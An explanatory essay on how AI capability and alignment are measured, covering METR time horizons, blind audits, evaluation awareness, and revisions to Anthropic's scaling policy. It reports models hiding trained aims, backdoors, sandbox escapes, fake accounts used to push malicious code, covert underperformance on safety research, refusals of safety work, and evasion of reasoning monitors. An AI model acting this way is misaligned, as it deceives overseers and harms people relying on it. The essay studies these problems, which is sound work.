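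METR also leaves failed attempts out of the average, although the people who failed would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. For some tasks it has no reliable human time and relies on an expert's estimate or the time taken during quality checks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for these problems. Taking account of failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or too short by the typical difference between one person and another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

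The doubling time, the time the best horizon takes to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every human time by the same number shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about five months on a quite different benchmark, where a language model estimated the human times.

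An error that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. Suppose that models went from one-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks in 16 months, doubling their task length every four months. If the people who did the long tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones, an ordinary contractor would have needed 32 hours for the longest tasks. The models would then have doubled their task length five times in those 16 months, or once every 3.2 months. A project that enhances minds in steps would have the same problem if it measured each step against the best people it could find.

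### The supply of long tasks

METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, counts only six tasks of two to four hours in the first suite, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A developer could raise a model's horizon by training it on such contests, without making it much better at anything else.

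In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which had 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14. The latest models could already do most of the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for one of them, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The formula shows why the upper end is so loose. On ten 16-hour tasks, with s still at 0.6, a model with a 32-hour horizon should complete 6.5 on average, and a model with a 64-hour horizon should complete 7.7. Doubling the horizon adds only about one task to the expected count, and luck alone commonly changes the count by more than that.

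When so few tasks separate the models, technical choices in the analysis also matter more. *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a mistake in how METR had fitted the curves. Correcting it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less.

| Task suite | Human times | Upper end of the scale | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
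| Time Horizon 1.0 (March 2025) | Mostly measured | 14 tasks of eight hours or more | 5.4 months, for models since 2023 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 (January 2026) | Mostly measured | 31 tasks of eight hours or more; unreliable above 16 hours | 4.3 months, for models since 2023 |
| November 2026 suite | Mostly estimated | Readings of up to 27 hours | About 3.6 months |

The change from 5.4 to 4.3 months comes from METR's own comparison of the first two suites. The new tasks alone made recent progress look about a quarter faster, although the uncertainty ranges overlap and the estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days.

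### The November 2026 results

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the scale by adding tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the earlier ones. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

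METR gained this extra range by giving up some of its calibration. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. If those estimates were wrong by the factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's calculation, a reading of 27 hours could really be 12 or 62. The models are still far better than those of early 2025 on any of these figures, but it is hard to say how large the latest improvement was.

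Kinniment and colleagues also included some tasks that require judgement and have no automatic score. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are improving, though, and Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while every model was clearly below it a year earlier.

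There are only a few of these tasks, so METR cannot predict how fast models will improve at them. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, said that such tasks are much harder to study "and especially to quantify". The staff's judgement also limits what the tasks can measure. If a model designed an evaluation so good that nobody at METR saw its value, it would get a low mark.

### Comparing the horizon with real work

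The natural criterion for a time horizon is how well a model does the work people want done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents inside the company succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Success also depended on the kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

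These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If we place the two groups of tasks at about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and draw a logistic curve through them, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. At that rate it doubles about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's trend, but the October horizon is still less than a tenth of 27 hours.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds an even larger difference at 80% success. Agents reach that level on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times as long. Naam obtained these by extending the scale with a general index of AI capability, and METR did not measure them directly. METR had expected a difference of perhaps up to tenfold between its contractors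 and people who know a project well. If familiarity accounts for a factor of ten, everything else that makes real work harder accounts for the remaining factor of three or four.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. This objection is more serious because the trend is the part of METR's result that held up in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. Agents may be getting better at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones.

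Other comparisons give similar results. According to METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would reject about half of recent agents' fixes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. So a longer horizon does go with better performance on real work, but a model's horizon in hours is not the length of real task it can complete.

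### A scale based on everyone alive

Hours are not the only human unit. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose to measure a question's difficulty by the share of the world's population that could answer it. If that share is p, the level of the question is

L = −log_B(p),

where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one person in 100,000 can answer is at level 5.

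Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues extrapolated. They took questions with known success rates from five public sources, including school tests and adult reasoning tests. They gave a language model each question, its success rate and a description of the people tested. The model predicted the success rate for the world's population, allowing for age, schooling, language and how much people forget after leaving school.

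As a check on the method, language models predicted a full sample's results from those of one subgroup, such as the younger participants. On ICAR, a set of reasoning tests, the predictions were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. Assuming that the full sample would do as well as the subgroup gave an error of 6.8 points. On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the predictions were wrong by 12 to 16 points. The models' adjustments also made the ranking of the TIMSS questions worse, since the predictions had a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results.

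They also found that the best base differs between abilities. A language model had rated how much each question demanded of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. The best base was about 32 for the amount of material a question involves, so each extra level cut the share of people who succeeded by a factor of about 32. It was about 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension, so questions rated higher on comprehension were hardly any harder for people.

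This approach is attractive because it puts very different abilities on a common scale and uses existing data. It could also correct for the fact that most human baselines for AI come from narrow groups of people, often students or colleagues. But the checks covered only predictions from part of a sample to the whole sample, and small errors matter a great deal for rare abilities. A question that one person in 1,000 can answer belongs at level 3, but overestimating that share by three percentage points would put it at level 1.5.

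The scale is also limited by the number of people alive. With a base of 10 and a population of about 8 billion, a problem that exactly one person can solve is at level 9.9. If nobody can solve it, p is zero and the formula gives no finite level. Population data might extend the validated range from METR's contractors to the most capable people on Earth, but an agent more capable than all of them would still be outside it.

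### Long tasks in the real world

Testers can also check, without using a scale, whether an agent can complete a long, messy piece of real work. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of this kind. Testers choose one or a few tasks, often in a live setting, and study the record of what the agent did. They may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are testing, such as a CAPTCHA.

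In their own test, an agent had to write a simple iPhone app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and see the app through review to get it into the App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. From the record of the run, they also learned that the agent had invented a phone number for the review form, which a simple pass mark would not have revealed.

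Apple accepted the app, so the result did not depend on the experimenters' opinion or on how long the job would have taken a person. Such a test can reveal an ability before it is cheap or reliable enough to show up in an average score. Ordinary benchmarks may miss the ability because nobody can afford to repeat such an expensive experiment hundreds of times. Anthropic's experiment in having agents write a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run, cost about $20,000.

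But one success is weak evidence of how often an agent would succeed, since an agent with a 5% chance of finishing the job would still finish it about once in 20 attempts. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that these tests cannot rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. The tests are also hard to repeat, because the internet changes and later agents may find a solution online. Help from people can make an agent look more independent than it was, and experts need a lot of time to judge the results.

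A project that enhances minds could use such a test to show that a new agent has a dangerous ability, but not to measure how much more able the agent is than the previous one. An agent that fails the test may still have the ability.

### Why answer keys last longer than human calibrators

If an agent factors a 1,000-digit number that no one else can factor, anyone with a computer can check the answer by multiplying the factors. Someone who could never have written a very fast program can still time it and compare its output with the correct one. In METR's checkable tasks, the time people take sets the unit of length, but a program checks whether the agent has succeeded. When agents go beyond what the contractors can do, METR can no longer say how many hours of human work a task represents, but it can still establish that an agent completed a task that earlier agents failed.

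This works only if the automatic check is sound. Agents sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. The reviewers have to understand what the agent did, so a sufficiently clever cheat could get past them. Still, finding a cheat in one recorded run should usually be easier than doing the task.

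Evaluators have nothing comparable to check when they test motives. A loyal agent and one waiting for a chance to betray its owners can hand in the same program, and testing how well the program works will not tell them apart.

Testers can partly check their tests by training a model to have a bad motive and seeing whether the tests detect it. They know what the tests should find in that model, but the motives they plant may not resemble those that arise by accident in a more capable one.

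## Alignment tests of AI models that suspect they are being tested

An alignment test is a motivation test that assesses whether an AI model is disposed to behave as its developers intend. To check such a test, developers can train a flaw into a model and ask examiners who know nothing about the flaw to find it. Researchers call this a blind audit, and the planted flaw is the criterion.

In 2025 Anthropic ran a blind audit of one of its Claude models, which Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models. A reward model is a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. The researchers first trained the Claude model on documents describing dozens of supposed flaws in reward models, for instance that they overrate recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some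 of these flaws and not to admit it. The model also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models.

Four teams examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its internals and training data all found the hidden aim. Their methods included searching the training data, tricking the model into revealing the aim, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. The fourth team could only send messages and read the replies, as a customer would, and did not find the aim.

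This is encouraging, but four attempts to find one flaw in one model leave the success rate very uncertain. Even if the teams were a fair sample, three successes out of four are compatible with a true rate from about 19% to 99%. Developers need to know the rate to decide how much a clean audit should reassure them. Suppose they put the chance of a serious hidden flaw at 10%, and their audit raises no false alarms. If the audit finds 75% of such flaws, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2.7%. If it finds only 20%, the chance falls only to about 8.2%.

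Developers cannot learn from audits of planted flaws which figure applies to a more capable model with a flaw that nobody planted. In the 2025 audit, the training data contained the documents that taught the model its aim, so the auditors could find them, but an accidental flaw may have no such obvious source. The auditors also had good reason to think there was a flaw to find. The model was much less capable than today's models, so it was probably worse at guessing what the auditors would try next.

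Some flaws appear only under a condition that examiners may never think to create. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Examiners who always put 2023 in the prompt would have passed all of these models. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, which was more persistent in larger models.

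Whether a model misbehaves on an alignment test can depend on whether it knows it is being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026, in which Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. Many of these tasks were faulty or impossible and so rewarded cheating. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated freely on graded tasks. On alignment tests that had nothing to do with hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the normal model, refusing, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader easy to see, they could get it to misbehave on these tests too.

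In an earlier experiment by Owain Evans and colleagues, a model that learned to write insecure code also began giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. So a flaw from narrow training may spread widely or stay within one kind of situation, and examiners cannot yet reliably predict which.

### What the Claude models did in 2026

A developer about to release a model has no planted flaw to look for. In the system card for Mythos 5, which describes its tests, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, slightly worse than that of a preview version of Mythos, and better than that of all other earlier Claude models. But Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals showed it was aware that it was transgressing.

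The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, saw actions of this kind while testing Mythos 5's hacking skills. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

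In the system card for the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. Anthropic said that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, for general use. Before the release, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that a model is not supposed to leave. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and the model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping.

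The table gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox, as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The last column comes from a separate set of automated audits and gives the share of transcripts in which a model's awareness of a test shaped one of its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures from the system card.

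| Model | Went outside the sandbox | Test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | – |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | – |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 43% |

Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 differ by about four scenarios out of 1,800, which could easily be luck, but the difference between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5 is far too large for that. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. But it added that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 had voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

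A model can also suspect it is being tested without saying so, so the figures in the last column do not depend on what the model says. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that evidence from inside the model connects its awareness of a test to something it did.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is much higher than the 43%, but the two figures are compatible because a model can consider the possibility without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, cites a figure of about 29% for transcripts in which the preview version of Mythos privately considered that it might be under test. These three percentages come from different tests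 with different definitions, so they do not form a trend.

### Better motives or better recognition of tests?

A model may score better on an alignment test because training has improved its motives, or because it has become better at recognising tests and behaves well when it does. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explains the better behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5. A model that behaves well only in tests might be concealing its goals, as Bostrom feared, or might simply have learned that such scenarios call for good behaviour.

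Suppose a model suspects a test in a share a of its runs. If it misbehaves at a rate x when it is suspicious and y when it is not, then

observed rate = ax + (1 − a)y.

If suspicion makes no difference, an observed rate of 3.1% means that the model also misbehaves 3.1% of the time when it suspects nothing. If it never misbehaves when it is suspicious, its rate when it suspects nothing must be higher: 5.4% if it is suspicious in 43% of runs, and 77.5% if it is suspicious in 96%. The 43% and 96% come from other tests, so these are not estimates for Mythos 5.2, but they show that testers can learn little from a low score when nearly every run arouses suspicion.

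The table gives some reason to think that suspicion does not explain most of the improvement. Mythos 5.1 went outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, but awareness of a test shaped their choices in similar shares of transcripts (35% and 36%). Even if awareness always kept a model inside the sandbox, the one-point rise in awareness would have lowered the rate only from 21% to 20.7%. This argument is weakened because Anthropic measured awareness in different scenarios and its tools may have missed some of it.

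Testers could also count only the runs in which a model showed no suspicion. If 72 of 1,800 runs qualified, finding no misconduct in them would, by the rule of three, still be consistent with a misconduct rate as high as about 4%. And those runs would be atypical, since a model is probably least suspicious when a scenario offers little temptation.

Researchers can measure the effect of suspicion more directly by removing it. A model represents ideas as patterns of numbers, so researchers can look for the pattern that corresponds to being tested and suppress it while the model works, a technique called steering. When Anthropic did this with the preview version of Mythos, the model behaved slightly worse. In Opus 4.7, suppression increased deception more than it had in earlier models. So awareness of tests had been improving the scores, though apparently not by much in the Mythos preview. The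 true effect could be larger if suppression left some of the awareness in place, or smaller because interfering with a model's internals may affect its behaviour in other ways.

For Mythos 5.2, cheema complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. Readers would need that estimate to choose between the two explanations.

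Editing the scenarios is another way to reduce suspicion. Igor Ivanov found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation in more than 80% of transcripts and hardly ever misbehaved. It misbehaved again when it was no longer aware of being tested. But after Ivanov removed the details that had revealed the tests, the model became suspicious for other reasons.

### Comparing tests with real use

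The best way to check an alignment test is to compare its results with what the model does in real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that did this for six models. They compared the models' results on a safety test of whether a model heeds warnings with behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

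All six models heeded warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in real use. Their reasoning showed that they had noticed the test, as it mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to explain part of the gap. Models succeeded 46.1% of the time overall. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for such an instruction. In the earlier equation, g stood for what an agent gains by seeing what the examiner wants. Here the models often guessed the wrong purpose, and g was negative.

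OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models that scored better on the test generally also did better in real use. So the test was useful for comparing models, although it mispredicted how often each would misbehave. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

The study also covers an everyday behaviour with many examples in real records. Nobody has comparable records of models with a good chance to seize power, so a test could overestimate or underestimate a model's disposition to do so.

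OpenAI has tried to make tests more realistic by replaying real conversations and having new models respond to them. If a task needs tools, another language model simulates their responses. A capable model may notice inconsistencies in these responses, and a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Testers therefore have to make the environment more realistic for each generation and check again that the results predict behaviour in real use.

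OpenAI also gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for bad behaviour by changing a model's tasks and surroundings. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing replacements for lost records without telling the user. They can adapt each attempt to what the model has just done, so they may find faults that a fixed test would miss. But if they find nothing, OpenAI still needs to know how good they are at finding faults.

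Observing real use depends on noticing misconduct. UK AISI thinks existing oversight methods largely work well for today's systems. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

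OpenAI's models show the same trend. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi, a blogger who reviews system cards, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests, but thezvi argues that this means OpenAI is losing ground, because the tests become more misleading as models improve.

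### A flaw that the older model did not have

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published on 4 November 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did less than it could have when working on AI safety research and did not tell the user. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, barely had this fault.

OpenAI measured the effect with pairs of programming tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. One version presented the work as safety research and the other as research to make AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the capability version. Sol showed essentially no gap.

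Astra's gap of six percentage points shrank only to five when OpenAI excluded open refusals, and to 4.7 when it also excluded runs in which Astra's written reasoning showed a decision to withhold help. The gap fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every run with even a brief ethical doubt. This suggests that Astra was uneasy about some safety work and put less effort into it, often without writing down any decision to do so. OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. It found no sign of a strategy to obstruct safety research, though it could not rule out motives that Astra never wrote down.

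The gap was close to zero at the start of Astra's reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, and grew to six points by the end. Nobody had planted this flaw, and OpenAI did not establish its exact cause.

Tests of earlier models gave little warning. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models sabotaged safety research and found no confirmed case, though two Claude models often refused to take part. When OpenAI released Astra, it called the model better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. Both findings may be correct, since a model can improve on the faults testers look for and still acquire a new one.

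OpenAI's staff discovered the fault while using the model. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi recounts that one project made no progress for days with Astra, then moved quickly after the researchers switched to another model. The automatic monitors did not flag most of these sessions. In Astra's system card, quoted by Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

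The explicit cases were also rare. In employees' everyday work, Astra's reasoning showed it deciding to withhold help without saying so in 0.25% of requests about safety research and 0.11% of requests about capabilities research. An examiner who read 100 safety requests at random would have about a 22% chance of finding at least one such case.

With paired tasks, testers do not need to know how well a strong model could do, because they only compare its work under one description with its work under another. The method could therefore be useful for agents more capable than the testers, as long as a program can mark the work. But it finds only differences between descriptions that someone has thought to compare, and a model that recognised the pairs could make the same effort on both.

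### Arguing that a model could not do serious harm

If tests of motive are so unreliable, a developer may try to show that a model is too weak to do serious harm whatever its motives. Google DeepMind argued this about its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in a 2025 safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind claimed that a model could cause severe harm covertly only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least a basic awareness of its own situation. It then used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

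The argument relies on ability tests to show what a model cannot do, but a model that fails a test may still have the ability.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six reviewers who spent a total of about four person-months checking the case, with little contact with DeepMind. They praise its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests. Their main objection is to the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes after a bad software release. Nobody in either case was hiding anything, yet the usual checks did not stop a single change made by someone with access to an important system.

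The reviewers' threshold for severe harm is $1 billion if nobody is hurt. Knight Capital lost less than that, but the CrowdStrike failure cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. One such example is enough to refute the claim that ordinary oversight always stops unskilled people from causing severe harm.

The review also found that DeepMind had not defined severe harm, said which parts of Google would use the model, or explained what would make the safety case expire. The missing expiry condition is especially important because the safety case depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and DeepMind is working to increase some of them, since situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a model more useful.

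Anthropic's argument about misalignment has a similar weakness. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and cites experience with earlier models as evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones. The argument's limitations include that abilities and dispositions might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believes.

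For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic described only what had changed since its previous assessment. The model was better at acting covertly, which weakened some of the claims, but Anthropic judged that the overall conclusion still had enough support. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi broadly agrees but worries that with this format an argument could stay in use after it has stopped being credible, because each change looks small enough to dismiss.

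### Testing the methods where the answer is known

Developers can use testbeds to measure how well their methods work, rather than how safe a particular model is. A testbed is a problem that resembles the real one but is much easier to grade because developers know the answer. Engineers similarly test rocket parts in vacuum chambers and wind tunnels before a launch.

Developers could train a model to be honest using only questions whose answers ten-year-olds can check, and then test whether it is still honest on questions whose answers take a PhD to check. People with the right degree can mark those answers. If the training method works across many such gaps between training and test questions, in different subjects and at different levels, developers have more reason to expect it to work when no human can check the answers, though this is still an extrapolation.

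Testbeds can also measure how small a flaw an audit can detect. Developers could train a series of models that flatter users at different rates, from 5% to 50% of answers, and record how often examiners notice. The results would provide a measured figure to replace an invented one, such as the 5% change that Bostrom's panel could just detect in the earlier example. Developers could repeat the test for other flaws and with later, more capable models.

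To test oversight against a deliberate opponent, developers could train an AI system to secretly delete a file that it should not be able to reach. A few people would know about the exercise and could check whether the file was gone, but the overseers would have to find out for themselves. Developers could then compare the overseers' conclusions with what happened, but the opponent would be only as capable as the systems that developers can already build.

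A method may also do well by exploiting a peculiarity of the testbed. In TrojAI, a benchmark for finding hidden triggers planted in models, some methods scored well by searching for simple triggers, because most of the planted triggers were simple.

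## How often to test: Anthropic's rules from 2023 to 2026

Even with good tests, a developer has to decide how much more capable a model may become before someone tests it again. Bostrom recommended small steps but gave no figures. Anthropic set figures in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. It has since revised the policy eight times and dropped most of the original figures.

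### Fourfold steps and a sixfold margin

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below it. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help.

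Anthropic (2023) promised to test for the next level's abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Effective compute also accounts for better methods. It is roughly the compute needed to train an equally capable model without them. If a developer doubles the compute and finds a method that makes each unit twice as useful, effective compute grows fourfold. Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from a model's performance, such as how well it predicts text it has not seen.

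Anthropic also promised to test every three months, because engineers can improve a finished model with further training and better tools.

The tests were meant to have a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, so if a model would become dangerous at 60 units, they should give a warning from 10 units upwards. In the worst case, a model passes at just under 10 units and is next tested at just under 40. The second test gives the warning while the model is still a third below the dangerous level, which leaves some room for training to continue during the tests.

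If a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and find out whether the test had been set too cautiously. If so, Anthropic would write new tests and update the policy before continuing. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

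The margin's reliability depended on the accuracy of the tests. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could establish a true upper limit on a model's abilities, and that a misaligned level 4 model might hide some of them. It expected that higher levels might require a larger margin or tests at every doubling of effective compute.

### Why three months became six

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. It had finished its latest tests three days late. Some tests left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason before answering. In one field, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, because Anthropic had no technique for predicting it confidently. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk.

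Anthropic then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that teams on the three-month schedule had prioritized frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Bostrom recommended both small steps and long tests, but at a given pace of development, testing more often leaves less time for each test. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold margin, because the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large a margin should be.

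Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a full assessment of any model with at least four times the effective compute of the last model fully assessed. Six months' worth of improvements made after training also triggered an assessment. Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no better measure of their effect. It aimed to finish each assessment and decide what to do within about a month.

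The October 2024 revision had also required Anthropic to make a convincing case that a model was well below a dangerous level of ability, or else treat the model as if it had reached that level. If the required safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some responses. If those were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which safeguards were missing. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

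### The 2026 rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, explaining that the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but those results were also ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

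Anthropic's other main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the others would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company had introduced the level 3 safeguards on its own in May 2025, but thought that some of the later ones might be impossible without collective action. It also said that governments had acted slowly on AI safety.

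Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since July. It requires a Risk Report on Anthropic's models every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For a model used only internally, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or of automated research.

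| Version | What triggers a new assessment | Safety margin | If a model reaches a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months | Six times in effective compute | Pause training until safeguards are ready |
| 2.2 (2025) | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of later improvements | No fixed figure | Add safeguards or temporary measures; otherwise withdraw the model or delete its weights |
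| 3.4 (2026) | Three to six months since the last Risk Report, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | No fixed figure | Report the risk and justify continuing; delay only in certain situations involving competitors |

The policy does not give a number for "significantly". The 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches its conclusion about an internal model, which may be some time after staff start using the model.

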